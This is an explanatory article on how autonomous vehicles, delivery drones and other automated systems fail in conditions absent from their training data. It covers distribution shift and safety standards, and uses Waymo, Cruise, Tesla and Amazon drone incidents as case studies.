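# How autonomous vehicles, supply-chain systems and medical systems behave in conditions they were not trained for, and how to test for it

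## What counts as an autonomous system, and when are its conditions novel?

An autonomous system is a machine or program that chooses and carries out actions without a person approving each one. A driverless taxi steers, brakes and navigates traffic with nobody at the wheel. In a supply chain, an ordering agent tracks a shop's stock and sales and sends purchase orders to suppliers on its own. In medicine, an automated insulin pump reads a glucose sensor every few minutes and adjusts the patient's dose. Engineers build and test such systems on some range of conditions, but in use the systems also encounter others, such as a flooded street, a product that suddenly sells at ten times its usual rate, or a patient unlike anyone in the trial. The safety of these systems depends largely on how they behave in those conditions, and on whether their developers could have found out beforehand.

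Definitions of an autonomous system differ a little. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) uses one that counts people as part of the system and requires only "little or no human supervision". *Assurance of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems* (2021), from the British defence laboratory Dstl, uses a stricter one, under which a system is autonomous rather than highly automated if it can respond to situations that nobody programmed or anticipated. Dstl also points out that this ability, which people value in these systems, makes it hard to be confident in them.

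A model that flags suspicious scans for a radiologist is not strictly an autonomous system, because a person decides what happens next. But it is used on patients unlike those in its training data, and a hurried clinician may act on its output with little checking.

### From sensor to action

Hodge and colleagues describe autonomous systems as a chain of four stages: sense, understand, decide and act. When a driverless taxi comes up behind a cyclist, its cameras, radar and lidar (a scanner that measures distance with laser pulses) record the scene. Perception software turns the recordings into a list of objects with positions and speeds, here a cyclist 20 metres ahead and a parked van beyond. Prediction software estimates where each object will be over the next few seconds, and gives a high probability to the cyclist swinging out around the van. A planner compares possible paths and selects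 one that keeps the taxi behind the cyclist. Low-level controllers convert that path into brake pressure and steering angle.

The ordering agent follows the same chain. It reads till records, forecasts demand with a model, applies a rule that balances the cost of empty shelves against the cost of unsold stock, and places an order. Likewise, the insulin pump takes a glucose reading, forecasts glucose levels, sets a dose and runs its motor.

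Each stage works on the output of the one before, so an early mistake affects later stages. If the perception software labels the cyclist as a road sign, the prediction software will treat it as stationary, and the planner may then produce a path that would be sensible only if the cyclist were not there.

### The operating domain and Level 4

Almost no developer offers a system for use everywhere. The conditions in which a system is approved to work, such as places, weather, speeds, patients or products, are its operating domain, which engineers call the operational design domain. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the standard vocabulary for automated driving, gives the example of a driverless lorry that carries parts from a seaport to a distribution centre 30 miles away, along one prescribed route and only in daytime. *Building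 Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which deals with railways, describes an image-based system whose operating domain has limits, set by subject experts, on brightness, on the rotation of the part in the picture (30 degrees either way) and on its displacement (5 millimetres).

A system is within its domain only when all of the domain's conditions are met at once. At midnight, the lorry is outside its domain even if the road is dry enough. SAE International notes that manufacturers may also set the boundary with revenue or risk management in mind, so a system would not necessarily perform badly outside its domain.

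SAE International sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 to 5. Up to Level 2, a human driver supervises throughout. At Level 3, the system drives, but a person must be ready to take over on request. At Level 4, the system performs the whole driving task within its operating domain. It also performs the fallback, which means that when it cannot continue normally, because a part breaks or the car is about to leave its domain, it must bring the car to a stable stop by itself. A passenger may therefore sleep during the ride. Level 5 is the same but has no limits on the domain. Today's driverless taxis are Level 4.

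Manufacturers assign a vehicle's automation level themselves, based on what they designed the system to do, and SAE International holds that no complete set of tests could verify that level. A passenger can therefore learn from "Level 4" who is supposed to deal with problems, but not how well they will do it.

A Level 4 vehicle can get stuck even when the place, road and weather are all within its operating domain. In one of SAE International's examples, the vehicle comes upon unannounced roadworks and cannot find a way past. It sends a request to a person elsewhere, who supplies a new path but does not steer the car. This is known as remote assistance.

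### Rare, out of domain, or missing from the data

People use "edge case" loosely for several things. Hodge, Paterson and Alexander (2026), in *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios*, define edge cases as statistical outliers that lie on the boundaries of the operating domain. This combines two ideas, rarity and position on the boundary, which a hypothetical driverless taxi can help separate. The taxi is approved for daylight driving in one European city, and its developers collected some extra recordings while building it.

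| Condition | Rare? | Outside the operating domain? | Missing from the training data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nightfall | No | Yes | No: the developers recorded night drives |
| A loose horse in the road | Yes | No | No: the developers staged it on a test track |
| A new model of hire scooter, launched last week | No | No | Yes |
| A Chinese traffic sign | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A condition is novel if it is absent or nearly absent from the data on which developers trained and tested the system, whether or not it lies inside the operating domain. The scooter is therefore novel and the horse is not, even though the taxi passes fifty scooters a day.

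In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) observe that the operating domain and the range of the training data are in theory unrelated, and that an input can fall inside either and outside the other. They still draw the training data as a region within the domain, because safety authorities recommend that developers specify the domain first and then gather data to represent it.

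Even data gathered that way leaves gaps, and Hodge and colleagues use traffic signs to distinguish two kinds. A rare sign may appear in so few training images that the model never learns it. The model may also fail to learn a sign that appears often enough, and so isn't novel, because the developers chose training settings that maximised the overall score. Novelty raises the odds of failure, but Dario and colleagues report from earlier research that models handle some unfamiliar inputs correctly and get some familiar ones wrong.

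### Three ways for a distribution to shift

Statisticians describe the gap between a system's training data and its conditions of use as distribution shift. If x is the inputs and y is the correct answer or the outcome that the system is meant to predict, the training data come from a joint distribution P(x, y), which gives the probability of every combination of x and y. Distribution shift means that the joint distribution is different in use. Since P(x, y) equals both P(x) × P(y given x) and P(y) × P(x given y), the shift can come from a change in any of these four terms.

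In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, P(x), changes, but the relation between inputs and correct answers, P(y given x), stays the same. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and deployed at night. The pixels are different in the dark, but the correct label for a pedestrian is still "pedestrian". A smeared lens has the same effect, as does a software module that works in Celsius when the rest of the system assumes Fahrenheit.

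The frequencies of the outcomes may change, so that P(y) differs while each outcome looks as it always did. Suppose that a model for reading chest X-rays catches 90% of patients who have a disease and correctly clears 90% of those who do not. In a hospital where 10% of patients have the disease, 1,000 scans yield 90 true alarms and 90 false ones, so an alarm is right half the time. Move the model to a screening clinic where 1% have it. Now 1,000 scans yield 9 true alarms and 99 false ones, and an alarm is right one time in twelve. Nothing about the model or the disease has changed. (P(y given x) has moved as well, as Bayes' rule requires, but only because the base rate did, and a developer who knows the new base rate can correct for it.)

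The relation between inputs and outcomes may also change, so that P(y given x) differs even though the inputs do not. Suppose an ordering agent has learned that a shop sells 40 cartons of milk on a dry Tuesday at the usual price with no promotion. Then the rival shop across the road closes, and on the next Tuesday with the same conditions, customers want 70. This shift is the hardest of the three to catch early because every input looks ordinary. The error can be detected only when the outcomes arrive, which takes a day for milk and years for some diagnoses.

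Real changes often combine these types. For example, a new kind of object on the road, which Dario and colleagues class as a semantic shift, both alters the images and adds an answer that had probability zero in training.

### What a test score covers

Developers usually measure accuracy on data held back from training. They commonly split one collection at random, so the test and training data come from the same distribution. Hodge and colleagues use the term "closed-world assumption" for the belief that data in use will also come from that distribution. The resulting score is a good estimate of how often the system is right under that distribution, but it does not measure accuracy under any other.

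Suppose a perception model scores 99% on daytime images, and a fifth of its use will be at night. Daytime use contributes 0.8 × 99%, or 79.2 points, to its overall accuracy, and night use could contribute anything from 0 to 20. Its overall accuracy is therefore between 79.2% and 99.2%, and no amount of further daytime testing will narrow that range. There may be good engineering reasons to expect a figure near the top, but the daytime score is not evidence for one.

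A model can also score well for the wrong reason. Suppose a developer trains a pneumonia model on X-rays from two hospitals. One of them treats much sicker patients, and its technicians place a metal marker in the corner of each film. The marker predicts pneumonia fairly well in these data and is far easier to detect than faint shadows in a lung. A model that relies on it will do well in training and equally well on the held-back films, which carry the same markers. At a third hospital, with different markers or none, its accuracy falls sharply. This is called shortcut learning, in which a model comes to depend on a feature that accompanies the right answer in the available data but has no lasting connection with it.

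Dstl points out that training data partly serve as a statement of requirements. The developer wanted the model to find pneumonia, but the requirement implied by the films was closer to "find pneumonia or the marker", and the test could not distinguish between the two. The model may also give no warning when the shortcut fails because, as Dario and colleagues note, neural networks often assign too much confidence to their wrong answers.

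### Failure without a fault

A behavioural failure is an unsafe or wrong action by a system whose parts are all working as designed. The pneumonia model at the third hospital is an example, because its hardware works and its code runs as written, but its output is wrong. A burnt-out lidar unit or a stuck wheel sensor is instead a component failure, which engineers have decades of practice in preventing, detecting and containing.

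The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) has separate road-vehicle standards for faults and behavioural failures. ISO 26262 covers hazards from faults in electrical and electronic systems. ISO 21448, on what ISO (2022) calls "safety of the intended functionality", covers hazards that arise without such faults, because the specification left something out or the technology was not up to the task. One of its examples is an automatic emergency brake that mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes hard on a motorway. ISO attributes this to a performance insufficiency, which is the brake's inaccurate perception, and a triggering condition, which is the set of circumstances that led it to misread this sign. A car can have such an insufficiency for years before it meets the triggering condition, which is why unfamiliar conditions matter so much for behavioural failures.

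Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, think that even ISO 21448 focuses too much on the vehicle and too little on the traffic around it. They are concerned about a car that detects everything correctly but then decides badly, for example by lingering in another driver's blind spot or braking so sharply for a car cutting in that the vehicle behind hits it. These are also behavioural failures in the sense used here.

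The two kinds of failure can overlap. A dirty camera is a component problem that also produces a covariate shift, and ISO concedes that one could describe an insufficient function as a systematic fault in its own right. The distinction is still useful because the remedies differ. A spare lidar unit protects against a broken one, but a second copy of the pneumonia model would make the same mistake as the first.

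### Known and unknown, safe and unsafe

If the trigger for a behavioural failure can be almost anything, developers need some way to keep track of what they have and have not dealt with. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2019), the forerunner of the present standard, sorts every scenario that a vehicle might encounter by two questions: do the engineers know about it, and does the system handle it safely? The answers give four groups, which the 2022 edition keeps:

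- Area 1: known and safe
- Area 2: known and unsafe
- Area 3: unknown and unsafe
- Area 4: unknown and safe

Testing and redesign aim to shrink the two unsafe groups. Engineers can remove the hazard from a known unsafe scenario by improving the system until it copes or by restricting its use, for instance by taking heavy rain out of the operating domain. An unknown unsafe scenario must first be found, which moves it into Area 2, where the repair work begins. A successful search can therefore lengthen the list of known problems without making the car any safer.

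Here, a scenario is "unknown" if the engineers have not thought of it and "novel" if it is missing from the training data. A team may have "loose horse" on its list of scenarios but have no recordings of one. That scenario is novel but known, so the team can at least plan for it.

Area 3 is hard to measure because developers cannot count scenarios that nobody has thought of. Under ISO's 2019 text, they should make it as small as they can "with an acceptable level of effort" and argue from systematic analysis, experiments and good design that little is left. According to *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025), ISO 21448 now requires developers to show that the remaining risk from unknown hazardous scenarios meets criteria set in advance, and to keep monitoring vehicles in the field. High coverage, meaning that tests have exercised a large share of a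 defined set of situations, is not enough to show this, because the set may omit the situations that matter.

### How a thousandth of the miles can cause most of the failures

ISO suggests picturing the size of each area as its share of all scenarios. Risk depends on how often a situation comes up and how often the system fails in it, so it is not proportional to an area's size.

Suppose 0.1% of a fleet's miles are novel, and the cars fail once per 100 novel miles and once per million other miles. In a million miles, the 1,000 novel miles produce 10 failures and the other 999,000 produce about one, so about 91% of failures happen on novel miles. In general, if a fraction q of miles is novel, with failure rate a on those miles and b on the rest, the novel share of failures is qa / (qa + (1 − q)b).

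The fleet as a whole fails about once in 91,000 miles, which is not its failure rate in either ordinary or novel driving. Halving the failure rate on ordinary miles would reduce total failures by less than 5%, while halving it on novel miles would reduce them by about 45%. If the company expands to a city where 1% of miles are novel, failures rise from 11 per million miles to about 101, even though the software is the same.

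The figures are invented, though, and the conclusion depends on them. If the cars failed only once in 10,000 novel miles, the share of failures that happen in novel conditions would drop from 91% to 9%. At about one failure in 1,000 novel miles, it would be half.

Liu and colleagues, however, cite a study in which over 90% of crashes involving autonomous vehicles happened with no unusual road conditions and no dangerous behaviour beforehand. They use it to argue against testing mainly for rare extremes, which is fair, but it does not show that unusual conditions are harmless. If such conditions made up 0.1% of miles and 10% of crashes, each of those miles would still be about 110 times as dangerous as an ordinary one. A road can also look unremarkable to a crash investigator and be novel to the software, as with the hire scooter. The study does give a reason to include everyday driving in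 any test programme. Liu and colleagues would have testers check basic skills such as following another car, as a driving examiner does, alongside the search for failures that nobody has foreseen.

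## How do driverless cars behave when the road is not as expected?

Most of the public evidence comes from Waymo, the leading US operator of driverless taxis and a subsidiary of Google's parent company, Alphabet. Its cars give more than half a million rides a week, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. They had several well-documented failures in 2026, but these are easy to misjudge without the overall record.

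By Waymo's own analysis, its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles to June 2026, Fortune reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (November 2026). The company also reports 95% fewer serious crashes, according to Rivers (2026) in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*.

Waymo's fleet has 18% as many crashes per mile as the human benchmark, which is an estimate of how often people would crash in similar driving. The benchmark is the weak point of this comparison, because there is no control group of human taxi drivers covering the same streets at the same hours, and the company that makes the estimate has an interest in the result. Still, the benchmark would have to be more than five times too high for Waymo's advantage to disappear.

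The Los Angeles Times' own analysis of federal data, mentioned in *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways*, found that Waymo's crashes per million miles are falling, even though its accidents in Los Angeles tripled in a year as the company put more cars on the road. The analysis does not compare Waymo's cars with human drivers.

The average also hides how the cars do in unusual conditions. Suppose that human drivers have one injury crash per million miles everywhere, and that a driverless fleet has 50 times that rate on the strangest 0.1% of its miles. Those miles add only 0.05 crashes per million to the fleet's overall rate. If ordinary driving adds 0.13, the fleet still has 82% fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers. These figures are invented, and nothing suggests that Waymo's cars are 50 times worse than people in any conditions. An injury-crash rate also leaves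 out dangerous acts that hurt nobody, which include most of the failures below.

The best sources on how driverless cars handle unexpected road conditions are recall filings. A manufacturer that finds a safety defect must report it to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, with a description, a chronology and a remedy. Waymo owns all its cars, so it carries out a recall by changing the software, or where and when the cars may drive, without letters to owners or garage visits. The filings are short and give the company's own account. Waymo left the form's space for the cause of the defect blank in its filings on roadworks and on floods.

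### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo began carrying passengers on freeways (motorways) in November 2025, in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) gives the company's account of the incidents that led to its first freeway recall. On 11 April 2026, a car in Phoenix drove past signs closing a freeway ramp and into a construction zone that had been on the road authorities' schedule. Five more cars did something similar on 19 April. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved the cars' awareness of closures. Then, on 18 May, seven cars in the Bay Area drove between the cones marking off a lane and into lanes where construction was under way.

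In Phoenix, the cars did not recognise the closure signs. Waymo said that in the Bay Area the software failed to recognise the construction zone, put too much weight on avoiding other hazards on the freeway, or both. The filing does not identify those hazards.

To illustrate the difference, suppose a simplified planner adds up the penalties for each possible path and chooses the one with the lowest total. Entering a lane that may be closed carries a penalty *w*, multiplied by the probability *p* that the lane is closed. Staying out of the lane means passing close to another hazard, which carries a fixed penalty of 12. The car therefore enters the lane whenever *p* × *w* is less than 12.

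- With good recognition and a wrong priority, *p* might be 0.9 and *w* only 10. The total is 9, and the car goes in.
- With a sensible priority and poor recognition, *w* might be 50 and *p* only 0.2. The total is 10, and the car goes in.

The two failures look the same to a bystander but need different repairs. Raising *w* corrects a wrong priority. It can also hide poor recognition, because at *w* = 100 the second car would stay out, but it would also avoid any open lane with a stray cone in it. Waymo's real planner is certainly more complicated than this, but any planner that trades one hazard against another can fail in both ways.

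The cars also kept driving at speed once they were inside the closed lanes. In CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*, passenger Elliot Slade describes a ride in May from San Mateo towards San Francisco. He says the car sped up as it approached the roadworks, although lanes were merging and there were construction signs, lights and police in the distance. Police chased it through the zone until it left the freeway for a residential neighbourhood. A closed lane is usually empty, so software that misses the closure may treat the lane as clear road, although Waymo has not given that explanation.

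Waymo reported a remedy to NHTSA that addressed each of these points. New software improved recognition of construction zones, ranked them higher relative to other hazards, and slowed the car when it detected a possible zone. It also improved the car's response to emergency vehicles in those zones. Waymo changed its operations to identify planned closures better and gave its remote assistance staff more scope to help a car that had entered one. The update began on 16 June, freeway rides started to resume on 25 June, and by 29 June every car capable of driverless operation had the new software. The recall covered 3,871 cars.

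Waymo's cars were in eight more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, Rivers reports from the later recall documents. On 6 November the company updated its software again to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", according to the filing quoted in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026). Three days later, three cars entered freeway lanes that workers had coned off for construction on Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. None of the eleven incidents involved a collision or an injury.

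The day after the Burlingame incident, a Waymo on Interstate 280 in San Francisco came up behind a traffic break. Traffic breaks are common on Californian freeways but little known elsewhere. As Hogan explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, one or more highway patrol cars switch on their lights and weave slowly across all the lanes, holding everyone behind them so that crews can clear debris or a wreck ahead. The Waymo tried to get past and was briefly on the shoulder before the police blocked that too.

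A traffic break has no sign, road marking or posted speed limit. Hogan had never heard of the practice before meeting one as a driver and was confused by it, but still slowed down and stayed behind the police car. Hogan had a general understanding that an officer swerving about with the police car's lights on does not want to be overtaken, which the software apparently lacked.

On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses driverless cars in the state, barred Waymo from operating or testing them on any Californian freeway. It called the repeated incursions "an imminent hazard to public safety", because construction zones have workers in them. The DMV noted that the November incidents came after an earlier restriction and after Waymo's corrections in the spring. The ban lasts until Waymo shows that its cars can detect and respond properly to construction zones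 and emergency vehicles, among other things. Until then, Waymo can still test on the state's freeways with specialists behind the wheel. The company also stopped driverless freeway rides in its other markets.

On 19 November Waymo filed recall 26E086, covering 4,488 cars of its fifth and sixth generations. Wilkins links the filing to a description of the defect as "improperly recognizing and failing to avoid" closed lanes. The description still includes both recognition and response, five months after a remedy for both. Waymo had no final remedy at the end of November, so it has removed freeways from the cars' operating domain for now.

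At half a million rides a week, the fleet gave nearly 2.9 million rides in the 40 days from 1 October to 9 November, so eleven entries come to about one in 260,000 rides. This rate is of limited use because most rides never go near a closed freeway lane. It would be more useful to know what share of the closures they encountered the cars got wrong, but neither the company nor the regulator has said how many closures there were. The share could be a hundredth of a percent or several percent, and a regulator would reasonably treat the two very differently.

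The incidents also came in clusters, with five on one day in April, seven on one day in May and three on one day in November. Cars running the same software are likely to misread a row of cones in the same way, one after another, until someone at the company notices, whereas a human driver usually makes such a mistake alone.

Under ISO's scheme for classifying scenarios, closed freeway lanes were a known unsafe scenario by the end of April and remained one through two rounds of software changes. The filings don't show whether any particular closure was also novel. Roadworks are common, but the arrangement of cones, signs, lorries and merging traffic differs at each site, and a model may handle most arrangements and fail on a few.

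### Floodwater

On 20 April 2026 an unoccupied Waymo came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. Its software detected the water and classed it as possibly too deep to drive through, but the car slowed down and drove in anyway. Waymo gave this account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which covers 3,791 cars. It defined the defect as a tendency on faster roads to slow but not stop for a lane that may be impassable. Geo News' *Google's self-driving robotaxis recalled again after software issue* (2026) places the event in San Antonio, Texas, during extreme weather.

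The perception system worked correctly here, including registering uncertainty, which is often the hardest part. The failure was in the decision, because the software's only response was to slow down, even when the water might be deep. Slowing down is right for a large puddle because it reduces the chance of skidding, but it does little about deep water, which can stall a car or carry it away at any speed.

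Whether the car should stop depends on the probability that the water is impassable (*p*), the harm if the car drives into such water (*L*), and the harm of stopping when it could have gone through (*s*). Stopping is better whenever *p* × *L* is greater than *s*, which means *p* is greater than *s*/*L*. If losing control in a flood is 100 times as bad as a needless stop, the car should stop at any probability above 1%. On a fast road *s* is higher, because a stationary car can be hit from behind. That might explain why Waymo limited the defect to higher-speed roads, though the filing gives no reason. A designer thinking mainly of puddles and rear-end collisions could reasonably decide that the car should slow down but keep going.

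Waymo restricted the cars the same day, using weather-related controls and map changes to keep them off fast roads when and where flooding was more likely. Like the November freeway recall, this narrowed the operating domain but did not change how the cars responded to water. The protection therefore depends on how well Waymo predicts where water will collect. In May, Waymo had to pause service in Georgia and Texas because cars were entering flooded streets, CBS News reports. In a letter on 11 May, NHTSA noted that the final remedy was still under development and asked Waymo for an amended filing describing it.

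### An officer's hand signal

Recall 26E087 concerns a crash on 8 May 2026 at an intersection where police were directing traffic by hand. The Italian site TecnoAndroid describes the crash in *Waymo, doppio richiamo per 4.488 robotaxi*, based on Waymo's filing. An officer signalled a Waymo robotaxi to stop, and it stopped at the line. Crossing traffic then hid the officer from its sensors. The intersection appeared clear, so the car pulled out and collided with a vehicle that emerged from behind a large obstruction.

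The software had read the officer's gesture correctly and chosen the right action, but it did not keep the instruction once the officer was out of view.

A car doesn't need to remember a red light, because the light stays on and the car can check it many times a second. An officer's hand signal lasts a moment but stays in force until the officer changes it. To obey it, the software must keep a record that the officer is present, even when a lorry blocks the view, and that the last order was to stop. The colliding vehicle posed a related problem because it was also out of sight, and the car moved off as if the space its sensors could not see into were empty.

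A car that stores an officer's instruction also needs a rule for when to discard it. If the car waits until the same officer waves it on, it may block the junction long after the police have left. If it discards the instruction after ten seconds, it could move too soon when a long lorry hides the officer for longer than that. Hogan adds some harder cases, such as a person directing traffic who is not a police officer, or a detour that leads a robotaxi onto a freeway where it is not allowed to drive. Each case requires a judgement about authority and context, which better cameras would not provide.

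Waymo began sending out a software update in mid-September and finished on 6 November, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. The formal recall followed on 19 November. TecnoAndroid attributes part of the delay to discussions between Waymo and NHTSA about how the cars should handle manual traffic control. In a similar earlier recall, described in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo's cars stopped for school buses and then set off again while the buses' lights were still flashing.

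These cases suggest that developers should test what a car does as well as what its software detects. A test that only checks whether the software labels objects correctly might have caught the missed signs in Phoenix. The San Antonio car would have passed that test because its software detected the water, and the car at the intersection would have passed for as long as the officer was visible. To catch those two failures, testers have to let the scene continue and watch what the car does next.

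### When stopping was right and moving off was not

The worst known case of a driverless car moving off when it should have stayed still happened in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. A car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked but struck her, and she ended up underneath it. The taxi's software classified the impact as a side collision, for which the programmed response was to pull over out of traffic, so it dragged her about 20 feet before stopping. She survived with severe injuries.

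Pulling over after a minor knock is a reasonable fallback, since a car standing in a live lane can cause another crash. It is safe only if the software has correctly identified what just happened, and a person trapped under the car is very different from the situation the designers had in mind. The first impact might have been hard for anyone to avoid, but the dragging resulted from a decision the software made afterwards, at low speed, because it had misinterpreted the scene.

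California suspended Cruise's driverless permits later that month. In November 2023 Cruise recalled 950 cars to change how they respond after a collision, and General Motors stopped funding the taxi business at the end of 2024. The behavioural failure was only part of the reason, as regulators also objected to how the company had disclosed the dragging.

### Cameras in glare and fog

Unlike a driverless car, Tesla's "Full Self-Driving" (FSD) is a driver-assistance system that a person must supervise throughout. FSD relies only on cameras. When sun glare, fog or dust degrades the picture, a component called degradation detection should identify the problem and warn the driver to take over. This component is a runtime monitor, which checks a system's inputs during use and flags unreliable ones.

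NHTSA opened an investigation into Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) system in low visibility in October 2024, after a 2021 Model Y with FSD engaged struck and killed a pedestrian. The original case included three other crashes, according to CarComplaints.com's *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare*. In March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis, the stage at which it decides whether to close a case or seek a recall. The analysis covers 3,203,754 vehicles and nine crashes, according to Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions*.

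In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, the software either did not detect the poor visibility or alerted the driver only just before impact. It also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Tesla updated the monitor after the fatal crash, but the update would have made a difference in only three of the nine crashes. NHTSA suspects there were more such crashes, because limits in Tesla's data and labelling kept the company from identifying them consistently.

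NHTSA described the conditions as "common". Low sun is an everyday event and can hardly be new to a fleet of three million cars. The system failed to detect that its cameras had stopped giving usable information. If fog hides a car ahead, the perception software may report no car, just as it would on an open road. The planner can distinguish the two situations only if it has a separate estimate of how far the cameras can see.

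A car travelling at speed *v*, which begins to brake after a delay *t* and then slows at a rate *a*, needs a distance of *vt* + *v*²/2*a* to stop. At 65 mph (29 metres per second), with a delay of 1.5 seconds and firm braking at 6 metres per second squared, that is about 114 metres. If fog cuts the range at which the cameras can detect a stationary car to 60 metres, the highest safe speed falls to about 43 mph. Handing over to a person lengthens the stopping distance, because the driver has to look up and understand the scene before braking. Each extra second at 65 mph adds 29 metres, so a warning immediately before a crash comes too late to help.

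Fog and glare affect radar much less than cameras, so radar probably would have helped to detect the vehicle ahead in some of these crashes. Tesla stopped using radar in 2021, and Jalopnik argues roughly that it should have kept it. But radar does not prevent all failures on unexpected roads. Waymo's cars carry lidar and radar as well as cameras, and they still drove into closed lanes and a flood.

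The investigation now covers radar. On 2 July 2026 NHTSA sent Tesla 24 requests for information, with answers due by 12 August, according to *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site 快科技. In one, the agency asks for everything connected with an internal Tesla document whose title translates as "radar saves us". NHTSA is also looking into Tesla's 2024 change to the warning, which went from red to yellow and lost its sound. The change matters because a monitor that detects fog perfectly still fails if the driver doesn't notice its warning.

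## How do delivery drones, warehouse robots and driverless lorries fail in unfamiliar conditions?

Machines that move goods fail in much the same way as driverless taxis. In most of the documented cases, the software took an action that would have been right in a different situation, because its information about the actual one was wrong or out of date. The public record is patchier than for taxis. It is best for drones, because two US agencies look into their accidents: the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses operators, and the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates causes. Nearly all the cases below come from one company, Amazon, so they don't allow a comparison between its drones and its rivals'.

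### Drones that cut their motors in mid-air

Amazon's current drone, the MK30, weighs about 83 pounds (38 kg). It takes off vertically on six propellers, cruises like a plane and drops parcels from about 13 feet. On 16 December 2024, two MK30s crashed within minutes of each other at Amazon's test range in Pendleton, Oregon. The fullest account is a Bloomberg investigation, reprinted in Claims Journal as *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025).

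Shortly before 10 a.m., one MK30 drone dropped a package at a dummy house, flew back to its pad and began to land. Its lidar, which measures height by timing echoes from the ground, gave a false reading. The software registered a landing and cut power to the propellers, as it should after touchdown, while the drone was still 217 feet up. A fall from that height takes less than four seconds, so nobody could have intervened. Four minutes later, another MK30 did the same at 183 feet.

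A recent software change had made the drones' lidar more sensitive and so more easily confused by rain, according to DroneDJ's *Amazon delivery drones crashed after mistaking rain for ground* (2025). A lidar pulse takes about 440 nanoseconds to return from the ground 66 metres below, but only about 7 nanoseconds to return from a raindrop one metre away. If the software mistakes the raindrop's echo for the ground's, it will calculate the drone's height as one metre.

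The sources disagree about whether it was raining. Bloomberg reported light rain and attributed the rain explanation to the NTSB. FLYING's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas* says the NTSB's final report found no rain in the area that day. The probable cause, copied in RecallCheck's *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30*, mentions only a wrong altitude indication from a recent software update, which led to a loss of engine power. The update is to blame either way, because it either made rain, a familiar condition, dangerous or produced false altitude readings in dry air, which is arguably worse.

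The previous model, the MK27, also had two squat switches, metal prongs on its underside that the ground pushed in at touchdown. One of Bloomberg's sources said the software confirmed a landing only if two of the three sensors detected one. In a case like the one at Pendleton, the lidar would have indicated a landing but both switches would have indicated flight, so the motors would have kept running.

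If each of the three sensors wrongly indicates a landing once in 1,000 flights, independently of the others, at least two will be wrong together on about three flights in a million. The switches helped because they worked on a different physical principle from lidar. Three lidars in the same shower would not give this protection, because the same drops could cause false readings in all of them.

Amazon removed the switches from the MK30 and has not explained why. One possible reason is that the company designed the MK27 to land in customers' gardens and later dropped that plan. Amazon spokesperson Kate Kudrna called Bloomberg's reporting misleading and said it was irresponsible to assume that replacing one system with another would have prevented a past accident. She said that Amazon had found ways to replicate the removed sensors and that the MK30 was safer than earlier models.

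If Bloomberg's source described the voting rule correctly, the switches would very probably have prevented these two crashes. Amazon's claim about overall safety has better support. Its older drones, which had the switches, still crashed at least four times in 2022, before the MK30 entered service, and three of those crashes followed a sudden loss of power, according to Drone News Africa's *Amazon suspends delivery trials after drones crash* (2025).

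Amazon also said that its tests push aircraft past their limits, which is a good reason to have a test range. But Amazon designed the MK30 to fly in light rain, so that rain was within the aircraft's limits.

Amazon paused customer deliveries in January 2025 and said the crashes were not the main reason. It had found that dust around its Phoenix base could also, in extremely rare cases, produce false altitude readings. Amazon discovered this covariate shift only after it began flying in the desert. The FAA approved changes to the altitude system on 12 March, and Amazon says the drone now uses several sensor inputs so that one bad lidar reading cannot cause an accident.

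In March 2025 another uncrewed aircraft, Pyka's Pelican, reduced power at the wrong moment and landed hard. According to RecallCheck's *PYKA INC PELICAN*, the NTSB found that a software error had switched the flight controls into the mode for abandoning a take-off.

### A crane on the delivery route

On 1 October 2025, two MK30s making commercial flights hit the same crane in Tolleson, Arizona, nine minutes apart. The NTSB's factual narratives, which the independent search site NTSB Reports (2025) carries, give the times:

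- 05:30: a mobile crane arrives at a building site about 1.25 miles from Amazon's base.
- 06:58: Amazon's ground crew scans the surroundings from a rooftop and finds no obstruction.
- 07:30 to 08:00: the crane's crew raises the boom, to a height that the operator later put at about 197 feet.
- 09:49: a drone on a route planned at about 200 feet hits the boom.
- 09:56: another drone leaves the base on the same route.
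- 09:58: it hits the boom too.

Ground crews scanned twice a day, in the morning and around midday. A crane that went up just after the morning scan could stand for about five hours before anyone at Amazon looked for it. Cranes are common, and the drones' software may well have had plenty of data on them, but a crane in that particular place was new.

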